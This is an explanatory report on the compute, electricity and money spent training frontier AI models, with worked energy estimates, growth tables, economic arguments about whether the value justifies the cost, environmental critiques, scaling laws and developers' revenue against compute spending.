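# AI training's growing cost and power use: whether the value justifies them and whether energy limits constrain scaling

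## From training compute to electricity and money

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes specialized chips, electricity to run them, and money for both. Since about 2010, developers of the largest models have roughly quadrupled the computation they use for training each year and roughly doubled the electric power. By 2025, a single training run could cost around half a billion dollars and draw more than 100 megawatts. People disagree about whether the resulting models are worth that much, and about whether a lack of power plants, limited grid capacity or local opposition will stop the growth. Both disputes depend on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

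### Compute, energy and power

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The weights usually start random. During training, chips run data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. A training run ends after some months, while inference continues as long as anyone uses the model.

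Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Frontier models are among the most capable and compute-intensive of their time. Training a recent one takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

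Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, and a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, is about what a large city draws. Energy is power added up over time, so drawing one gigawatt for one hour uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh), or 3.6 trillion joules. A cluster of chips that draws 100 megawatts (MW), a tenth of a gigawatt, for 100 days uses 240 GWh. A utility has to build lines and plants large enough for the peak power, while fuel use and emissions depend on the total energy used.

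### From operations to gigawatt-hours

Two formulas connect the count of operations to the grid:

energy = facility overhead × training compute / operations per joule

average power = energy / duration of the run

The figure for operations per joule has to be what a cluster achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, the chip xAI used to train its Grok models, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at a rated power of 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Real training runs fall far short of that, partly because chips sit idle while data moves between them. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research nonprofit Epoch AI, reports typical utilization of 30–40% of peak speed.

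A server's supervising processors, memory, fans and network equipment roughly double the power draw of its chips alone. But servers seldom reach their rated maximum. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements on an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from larger clusters. Even the heaviest training workloads drew on average no more than 76% of the rated 10.2 kilowatts. Many published estimates multiply the rated power by the hours, which gave errors of 27–37% on the paper's workloads.

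Finally, the facility's cooling and electrical losses add 10–30% to the electricity the computing equipment uses. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment.

### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The largest training run on public record is the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example here assumes a run of that size on H100s, at 35% utilization, over 100 days. For the power draw, it uses the factors from Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate: 2.03 for the hardware around the chips, 1.2 for the facility, and an average draw of three quarters of the peak.

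1. Each chip achieves 0.35 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 3.46 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
2. With its share of the other hardware, it draws 700 × 2.03 × 0.75 = 1,066 watts on average. That gives 3.25 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, less than a quarter of the data-sheet figure.
3. The computing equipment therefore uses 5 × 10²⁶ / 3.25 × 10¹¹ = 1.54 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 428 GWh. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 513 GWh for the whole facility.
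4. Over 2,400 hours, 513 GWh is an average of 214 MW. The run occupies about 167,000 chips, and the facility's peak draw is about 285 MW.

The size is plausible, since xAI's Memphis data center had 200,000 chips and a capacity of 300 MW by May 2025. But Epoch AI's published estimate for Grok 4 is about 40% lower, at 310 GWh. That is still as much energy of all kinds as 4,000 Americans use in a year. The power factors are identical, so nearly all of the gap comes from the chip-hours. The worked example uses 401 million chip-hours, while Epoch AI assumed 246 million, which it inferred from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and the scale-up to Grok 4.

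xAI would have needed 57% utilization, well above the usual range, to fit 5 × 10²⁶ operations into 246 million H100-hours. This figure assumes 16-bit numbers, the format used for the peak speed above. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit numbers, which could in theory double the operations per joule. Or one of the two estimates may be wrong, since Epoch AI warns that both rely on vague public statements. Changing the utilization assumption alone shifts the electricity estimate from about 450 GWh at 40% to 600 GWh at 30%, so an outsider can say little more than that training used several hundred gigawatt-hours.

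Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price also gives the cost of a training run. Epoch AI multiplied its 246 million chip-hours by $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and got about $490 million. A second calculation, which added the depreciation of purchased chips to the power bill, gave the same figure. At $2 an hour, the 401 million chip-hours in the worked example would cost about $800 million. These sums cover only the use of the hardware during the run. Building the cluster costs far more up front, an estimated $7 billion for xAI's Memphis site.

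### Why power rises more slowly than compute

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and drew about 4.8 MW. Training Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and drew about 110 MW. Between the two, compute rose more than 1,100-fold, or by a factor of about 4.4 a year, while power rose only 23-fold, or by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

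The two formulas account for the difference. Power is compute divided by efficiency and by duration, so the growth rates divide in the same way:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With compute growing 4-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.26-fold, EPRI gets 4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27. That is close to the growth in power seen in the record, though the rates vary with the period and with the set of models or chips:

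| Quantity | Growth per year | Measured on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 5× (range 4–6×) | frontier language models since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute | 4.2× | ten largest models at any time, since 2018 | EPRI |
| Chip efficiency | 1.4× (range 1.3–1.6×) | nine widely used AI chips | EPRI |
| Chip efficiency | 1.26× | 47 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | EPRI |
| Run length | 1.26× | notable models since 2010 | EPRI |
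| Run length | about 1.5× | frontier models since 2018 | EPRI |
| Power per run | 2.1× (range 1.9–2.2×) | frontier models since 2010 | Epoch AI |
| Cost per run | 2.4× | frontier models | EPRI |

Using the row with 5× compute growth and the same two divisors would give power growth of 2.8-fold a year, faster than the record shows. Using the frontier models' own growth in run length lowers that to 2.4-fold. Number formats explain some of the remaining gap. Epoch AI credits better hardware with a 12-fold saving in power over ten years, lower-precision arithmetic with an 8-fold saving and longer runs with a 4-fold saving, for a combined factor of 384, or about 1.8 a year. The remaining growth in power comes almost entirely from the number of chips, since the draw per chip rises by only a few percent a year.

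Of the three savings, longer runs have the least room left to grow. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120. A run longer than 14 or 15 months makes no sense, because a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, can finish at the same time with a better model. Commercial pressure probably sets the limit well below that. If run length stopped growing while compute kept quadrupling each year, power per run would grow 2.9-fold a year instead of doubling. Developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, and EPRI cautions that the factors are not independent. A more efficient chip may likewise lead a company to buy more computation and use the same amount of power.

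Spreading the same computation over a longer run lowers the power it draws but not the energy it uses. As runs have become longer, energy per run has therefore grown faster than power per run. By the round numbers above, energy per run has grown by a factor of 4 / 1.4, or nearly threefold, each year.

All of these rates describe the period up to 2025, since developers have disclosed little about the size of later runs. But the data centers used for such runs have kept pace with the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the size of the largest single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

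### Final runs, experiments and inference

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of an AI company's chip use. Before it, the company runs smaller experiments, generates synthetic training data, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. The sample is small, and each estimate has wide error bars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed, and probably of the electricity, than of the spending.

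OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had taken the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still made up 10 to 20% of R&D compute, they used 5 to 10% of the company's total.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, leans further toward research. Its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing shows that it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of that went to serving customers and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. The total is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

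In 2025 Epoch AI judged that AI power went in roughly equal parts to training, experiments and inference. Many people assume instead that inference dominates, and Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) contains one argument for that view, which is that training Grok 4 took only about 0.2% of all the electricity AI used in 2025. This is weak evidence because it compares a single final run with a worldwide total, leaving out experiments and every other developer's runs.

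Inference could still be the largest use of compute across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute goes to companies other than the frontier developers, and those companies may well use a smaller share of it for training. Judging by spending figures, R&D takes up half or more of the frontier developers' compute.

### How much power AI uses in total

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had a total power capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It roughly tripled each year, growing faster than power per training run, as one would expect of a company that was also adding users and experiments.

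The 30 GW figure is already out of date. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote only of "tens of gigawatts". Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. Dividing that by a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency gives growth in power capacity of about 1.9-fold, which would put the total somewhere above 50 GW by the end of 2026. This estimate is extrapolated from chip sales and could easily be off by 10 GW. Some chips sit in warehouses before they are installed, and much of the growth in computing speed comes from 8-bit arithmetic, where efficiency may have improved faster than 40% a year.

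Capacity is the power the sites could draw at full load. The standard source for the electricity they actually used is the International Energy Agency (IEA). Using IEA data, Our World in Data reports that all data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a thousand GWh) in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh of that, or 0.5% of the world's electricity, which is an average draw of about 18 GW over the year. This is compatible with 30 GW of capacity in the final quarter, because part of the capacity came online during the year and sites run below their maximum. These estimates of electricity use are uncertain. S&P Global's figures for data centers are about 60% higher than the IEA's, and cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out, explains only about two thirds of the difference.

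The share of electricity used by data centers varies widely by location. In the United States, data centers use about 5% of all electricity, and AI-focused ones probably use around 2%. Data centers of all kinds use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than 25% in Virginia.

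## The argument that value, not expense, should set the spending

A training run that costs half a billion dollars, on a cluster that cost $7 billion to build, is expensive by almost any standard. Defenders of such spending argue that the cost means little until it is compared with what the resulting models are worth. This value-of-output argument is reasonable, but it needs more premises than its defenders usually state, and some of them are hard to check.

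### The premises

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 talk at Stanford University that he does not care whether the company burns $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it stays on a course to create "way more value for society than that" and finds a way to pay its bills (transcript in Stanford eCorner, *The Possibilities of AI*, 2024). He was answering an interviewer who had noted that OpenAI burned $520 million in the previous year.

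Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. More compute makes models more capable.
2. The added capability is worth more to society than the compute costs.
3. That cost includes any harm to people outside the company.
4. No other use of the same money and power would do more good.
5. The developer can pay its bills, from revenue or from investors.

Therefore the developer should spend the money, however large the sum.

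Altman took for granted that more compute makes models more capable, and he left out harm to outsiders and other uses of the money. The conclusion does not follow without premises about all three. A project can be worth more than its owner pays and still leave society worse off, or do less good than another use of the money. With all five premises, the conclusion is nearly a truism, so the disagreement is over whether the premises are true.

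Timing matters too, because Altman's condition was that the value arrive "eventually". In the same talk he said he could imagine AI having PhD-level ability in any field without detectably changing global economic growth for years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $50 billion spent today has to return about $130 billion in ten years to break even.

### What work would be worth if computers matched the brain

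The main reason to expect very large value is a calculation by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has long studied the economics of advanced AI. He set it out in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Shulman asks what would follow if a computer could do a skilled professional's work on the same power.

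1. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. In an hour, 20 watts adds up to 0.02 kilowatt-hours, which costs about a quarter of a cent at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each kilowatt-hour would therefore produce $5,000 worth of skilled work.
2. A computer can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour that comes to $876,000, or in Shulman's words "close to a million dollars".
3. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at a rate of about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Capturing 5% of it would give each of 8 billion people 1.25 million watts, which Shulman rounds to a million.
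4. A million watts would run 50,000 brain equivalents. At $876,000 each, their work would be worth about $44 billion a year for every person on Earth. Shulman's figure is "more than $50 billion", which one gets by using the unrounded 1.25 million watts.

He makes a similar calculation for chips. An H100 costs around $30,000 and, in his estimate, performs about as many operations per second as a brain. If it did $100 worth of work an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours.

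The argument uses real figures for the brain's power use, wages, sunlight and the price of the chip. It assumes that software can turn one brain's worth of computation into a top professional's work, that hardware becomes as efficient as the brain, that people capture a twentieth of the Earth's sunlight, and that an hour of such work still sells for $100 when there are 50,000 times as many workers as people. Shulman acknowledges that he values the work at today's prices.

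For decisions about spending now, the brain's efficiency matters less than one might expect. Using the power factors from the Grok 4 example, an H100 with its share of the server and the building draws about 1,280 watts, or 64 times as much as a brain. That is still only 15 cents of electricity an hour. If one chip could really do $100 of work in that time, the 64-fold gap would hardly matter. (In practice, as Shulman notes, an H100 has too little memory for a very large model, so many chips would have to share one and run it many times over.)

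The price of the work matters far more. At $1 an hour instead of $100, the chip would need 30,000 hours to earn back its price, or almost three and a half years of continuous work, even without counting electricity. By then much better chips would be on sale. So the calculation is a good reason to take very large spending seriously, but it doesn't show how much to spend this year.

### Average value and marginal value

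An economist would answer that question with a rule. Keep adding compute until the marginal value, what one more unit adds, has fallen to the full marginal cost:

value of one more unit = developer's cost of that unit + cost of that unit to everyone else

The table shows an invented example, in billions of dollars. Each unit of compute costs the developer 10 and costs outsiders another 2.

| Units | Total value | Average value per unit | Marginal value | Total value minus developer's cost | Total value minus full cost |
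|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| 3 | 71 | 23.7 | 11 | 41 | 35 |
| 4 | 78 | 19.5 | 7 | 38 | 30 |

A developer with four units of compute could truthfully report that they are worth almost twice what they cost, so buying all four passes Altman's test, which compares total value with total cost. But the fourth unit cost 10 and added only 7 in value, so the developer would have done better to stop at three. Society would have done better with two, because the third unit adds 11 in value but costs 12 when harm to outsiders is included.

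Marginal value can be far below average value. Shulman says that, historically, each doubling of compute produced about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. If revenue grows as the 0.2 power of compute, one more unit brings in only a fifth of the average revenue per unit. An industry could then earn four times its costs and still lose money on each unit it adds. Shulman expects the exponent to rise to one or more as AI learns to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The next section uses revenue figures from the past two years as a first check on that prediction.

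The rule also has a weakness, because it assumes each addition is worth less than the one before. A model that can do nine tenths of a job still needs a person beside it, while a model that can do all of the job may not. Suppose a fifth unit in the example crossed such a threshold and raised the total value from 78 to 110. The fourth and fifth units together would then add 39 for a full cost of 24, although the fourth alone would not be worth its cost. Where such thresholds are likely, a developer has to compare whole plans rather than single steps. This argument is easy to abuse, since anyone whose last unit disappointed can claim that the threshold is close.

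### Waiting, and other uses of the money and power

The example so far treats the values as known, but a developer commits billions of dollars before it knows what the model will be able to do, and it cannot get most of the money back. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion and its models are equally likely to be worth $25 billion or $1 billion. The expected value is $13 billion, so building now yields an expected profit of $3 billion. If waiting a year would reveal which case holds, the company could build only in the good one. Its expected profit would then be half of $15 billion, or about $6.8 billion after discounting at 10%. Waiting is therefore worth more than twice as much as building now, even though the expected value of building now exceeds its cost.

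Waiting also makes the computation cheaper. If chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the same training run needs about 30% less electricity a year later.

Waiting has two drawbacks. First, the company may not learn more just by waiting, because the best evidence of what a larger model can do comes from training one somewhat larger than the current model. This favors spending in stages over either waiting or committing everything at once. Second, a rival could get a head start. If that cut the good outcome from $25 billion to $15 billion, the expected profit from waiting would fall to $2.3 billion, and the company should build now.

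Market prices partly account for the other uses of these resources. A company that outbids a factory for electricity to run a data center presumably expects to produce more with it. But bids also depend on wealth, so a poor household may value heat more than a company values one more experiment and still be unable to outbid it. Research effort has other uses too. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue that the pursuit of scale draws attention away from applications in health, education and climate. How strong that objection is depends on how much large general-purpose models contribute to those fields.

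### Private revenue and social value

Altman's two conditions differ. Paying the bills requires revenue or investors, while value for society is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. Revenue can fall well short of social value, because many users would pay more than the price and others pay nothing. Revenue can also exceed social value. A company that sells text for spam earns money from the spammer, while everyone who sorts through the spam loses time. Some revenue merely moves from one company to another. The prices that developers pay may also not account for pollution or higher electricity bills for other customers.

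Investors' willingness to fund a $50 billion loss shows that they expect profit, which is some evidence of value to customers. It is weaker evidence of value to society, and competition weakens it further. Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can spend either $10 billion or $40 billion on compute. If they spend the same amount, they split the market evenly. If one spends more, it takes 90%. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

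| | B spends 10 | B spends 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends 10** | A: 40, B: 40 | A: 0, B: 50 |
| **A spends 40** | A: 50, B: 0 | A: 10, B: 10 |

Each company earns more by spending $40 billion, whatever its rival does, so both spend it. Their combined profit falls from $80 billion to $20 billion, and the $60 billion difference has gone only to competing for market share.

This result depends on the extra compute creating no new value. If it improved the models enough to enlarge the market to more than $160 billion, both companies would end up better off than they started. Competition may also force them to cut prices, in which case users gain some of what the companies lose. So a race is not always wasteful. But companies in a race will spend heavily whether or not the spending creates much value, so outsiders cannot treat the spending as proof that it does.

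Shulman describes the same pressure between countries, as seen in export controls on chips and subsidies for domestic chip industries. He thinks each rival bloc would dislike being militarily helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant, which leaves room for agreements that all of them prefer to a race. Such agreements need verification and enforcement, which he doubts governments could improvise late in the race.

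### Risk as a cost

If more capable systems are also more dangerous, the danger should be weighed against their value, along with the expense. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones models the extreme case, where the danger is human extinction. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones stresses that he made up the risk figure for illustration.

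The decision is again marginal, weighing the gain from one more year of AI use against the added risk. Average US consumption is about $40,000 a year, and estimates based on people's willingness to pay for safety usually value a year of life at about $250,000. One more year of AI use brings a gain worth 10% of average consumption, or $4,000, for each later year of life. It also brings a 1% chance of losing each of those years, an expected loss of $2,500, so using the AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is $5,000, and the best choice is never to start.

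In the 1% case, people should stop at some point, because a year of life becomes more valuable as they grow richer. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Economists describe this with a risk-aversion coefficient, and a higher coefficient means that extra consumption matters less. In the second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and asks how large a risk of extinction would be acceptable.

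| Risk aversion | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Acceptable one-time risk | Acceptable one-time risk if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the one-time model) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is high, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable one-time risk only slightly, from 4.9% to 7.1% at a coefficient of 2, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make a person. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, since they are the same kind of good as the lives at stake.

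This is a problem for any version of the value-of-output argument that only adds up dollars. In Jones's models with higher risk aversion, the last $49 billion of Shulman's $50 billion per person is worth very little, so the total justifies less risk than it seems to. Medical progress would be a better reason to take risks than the quantity of output.

The models leave a good deal out. Jones notes that if spending on safety lowers the risk, it can be best to delay until the risk has fallen. He also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that a society may do well to adopt a transformative technology more slowly when its harms are partly irreversible. No one knows how much risk an additional unit of training compute adds, so the models can't be used to decide whether a particular run is justified. They also describe a choice made on behalf of everyone, whereas a company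 that decides alone has an incentive to accept more risk than is optimal in the models, because most of the people it endangers are neither its owners nor its customers.

### The case for scrutinizing resource use itself

Some researchers reject the idea that a valuable result excuses heavy use of computing. Their criticism began when training runs were tiny by current standards. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the emissions from training several language-processing models. They measured power draw over runs of up to a day and scaled it up to the full training times. Their highest estimate was 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide for a neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs for a model. That is about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, including fuel.

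The search had improved a translation system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.1 points, for at least $150,000 of computing at list prices. Strubell and colleagues were in effect complaining about marginal value. Machine translation was obviously useful, but it was far from obvious that another tenth of a point was worth the price. They also suggested that the energy might be better used to heat a family's home.

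In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used the name "Red AI" for research that gets better results through massive computation. They argued that the computation needed for such a result is proportional to the computation for one example, times the number of examples, times the number of experiments, while performance improves at best logarithmically as these quantities grow. In a sample of 60 conference papers, they found that most aimed at accuracy and few at efficiency. They wanted reviewers to consider efficiency alongside accuracy, and researchers to publish the "price tag" of their results. They still considered Red AI valuable and did not want to abolish it, and they accepted that larger investments still improved results, though at a declining rate.

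*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) recast the objection as one of justice, pointing out that the risks and benefits of language models "do not accrue to the same people". Residents of the Maldives, threatened by rising seas, would bear part of the climate harm from large English-language models, while no one was building comparable models for Dhivehi, their language. Showing that total value exceeds total cost does not answer this objection, because nothing obliges those who benefit to compensate those who are harmed.

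Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, answered the environmental part in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. They recalculated the architecture search's emissions using the hardware and data center on which it had actually run, and the estimate fell 88-fold, to 3.2 tons. The design it found then saved 48 tons in training a single later model, the chatbot Meena, which was 15 times what the search had emitted. The tenth of a BLEU point had been a poor measure of the search's value, most of which came from later use of the design. Patterson and colleagues nonetheless agreed that efficiency should be a criterion for publication.

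They were less successful as forecasters. A year later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best existing practices. They noted that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years. But Google's total was growing, so a steady share still meant more energy. The power used per frontier training run has also kept doubling each year. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds similar growth in carbon emissions, which cleaner electricity seems unable to stop.

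### From efficiency to the burden of proof

Recent work usually attributes the missing plateau to the rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. With AI, total energy use rises if halving the energy per answer lowers the price enough for people to ask more than twice as many questions. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, brought the idea to the center of the AI debate, which they thought had focused too much on direct effects.

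The efficiency gains are large. Google reported that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold within a single year. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) contrasts this figure with the company's own warning that AI's rising energy demand may make it harder to cut emissions. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) agrees with a version of Shulman's point, that language models use much less energy per task than human labor does, but argues that usage grows faster than efficiency.

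The rebound effect means we shouldn't count on efficiency to limit total energy use, but it doesn't show that the additional use is wasteful. When cheaper answers lead people to ask more questions, the new questions are presumably worth the lower price to them. However, their choices don't account for the burden on everyone else.

Some critics go further and ask builders to justify growth in advance. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examined sustainability reports from Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and the data center operator Equinix. It found improvements in efficiency and purchases of clean power, but no commitment to limit total use. Under its principle of "digital sufficiency", anyone who wants to expand data centers must show that the expansion reduces total environmental burdens rather than moving or postponing them. *On the (im)possibility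 of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) is stricter, calling for an "extremely well argued case" for using large language models at all and for a public negotiation over their worth, preferably without the AI industry. It rates their benefits low because it claims that people use them largely for misinformation, surveillance and "desire creation", but it cites only one source for this claim, which needs much better evidence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also raised the issue of public consent, speaking of the industry's need for "social permission".

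The sufficiency test is too strict as a general rule because it counts only energy savings as a benefit. A new hospital would also fail it, unless it replaced something that used more energy. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) takes a milder position. It treats scaling as neither the default nor something always to discourage, and recommends comparing every large model with a simpler one. That comparison applies the marginal rule, since it measures the benefit of the additional size.

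People who judge AI training by the value of its output would disagree much less with environmental critics if developers paid for all the harm they cause. Developers' costs would then include the harm from emissions, and a project that still made a profit would have covered it. Where developers do not pay, looking at resource use directly is a crude but defensible substitute for the missing price. Both approaches require figures that developers seldom publish. Patterson and colleagues could correct an 88-fold error because several of them worked at Google and knew how the search had run.

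## What additional compute has returned so far

More training compute lowers a language model's prediction error by an amount researchers can forecast well, but the financial or other benefits that follow are far harder to forecast. Evidence on these benefits comes from company accounts, surveys of users and experiments with workers. Little of it isolates the value added by extra compute, which a decision to spend more depends on.

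### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. (Formally, loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of that probability.) A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

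loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The constant 1.69 is the loss that remains no matter how large the run is, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks the corresponding term by the same proportion.

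The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, for about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

1. At that size the formula gives 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, a loss of 1.937.
2. With ten times the compute, N and D can each grow by the square root of ten, or 3.16-fold. The two terms shrink to 0.0565 and 0.1182, and the loss is 1.865.
3. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.814.

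The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, or 3.7%, and the second by only 0.051. The second also takes ten times as much additional compute, so each operation in it yields about a fourteenth as much improvement. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to data they reconstructed from the paper's charts. Returns also diminish with their constants, but the first step lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.072.

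A 3.7% improvement in loss can matter more than its size suggests, because loss is an average over all tokens, including many that are easy for any model and others that are impossible to guess. The improvement may be concentrated in the few tokens that take some understanding to predict, such as the result of a calculation. Small gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and an error at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 5% of jobs, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes 37%.

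The same fall in a model's loss might make it good enough for a new kind of work or leave it just short, and the value of that work depends on wages, the cost of errors and what else could do the job. Scaling laws include none of these factors, so they support the premise that more compute makes models more capable, but not the premise that the added capability is worth its price.

### Training, inference and better algorithms

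A larger training run is only one way to get better answers. A developer can also let a model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of AI, *GATE* (2025), expresses the trade-off as:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

According to the paper, a model can roughly match one trained with 10 times as much compute (10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁰, for example) if it uses 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. Most single techniques can trade only one or two factors of ten, and a model can't do tasks far beyond its trained ability however long it runs.

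Training is a fixed cost, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them at almost no expense, while inference costs money with every answer. Suppose a model answers a question for one cent but needs a dollar of inference to match a model ten times larger on a hard question. If training the larger model costs an extra $4.5 billion and its answers still cost one cent, it becomes cheaper than longer inference only after about 4.5 billion hard questions.

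Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given result. According to studies cited in *GATE*, the requirement halves every 9 to 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Physical training compute has grown about fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly 27–40% of the growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic progress). The two sources of growth are not fully separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use much of the developers' compute.

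### Revenue against compute spending

Company accounts give the hardest numbers on what customers will pay. The table covers the two largest independent developers, in billions of dollars.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 0.63 | loss of more than 8 |
| Anthropic, first quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.39 | loss of 1.7 |
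| Anthropic, second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | profit of 1.0 |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | nearly 10 | about 1.7 | loss of 0.6 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 16 | 0.8 | loss of 20.9 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (expected) | 35 | 50 | 0.7 | not published |

Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Tom's Hardware, citing the later public filing, reports that the company earned only $0.40 in revenue per dollar of compute in early 2025. That figure had risen five-fold by mid-2026, partly because Anthropic contracts for most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand surged, revenue rose faster than compute spending could.

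Anthropic swung to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. It also booked $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, without which it would have made a profit. Anthropic gained about $3.20 of revenue for each additional dollar of compute from the first quarter to the second, but only about $1.20 from the second to the third. Its average revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter was still about $1.70. These marginal figures are rough, because research done in one quarter brings in revenue in later ones.

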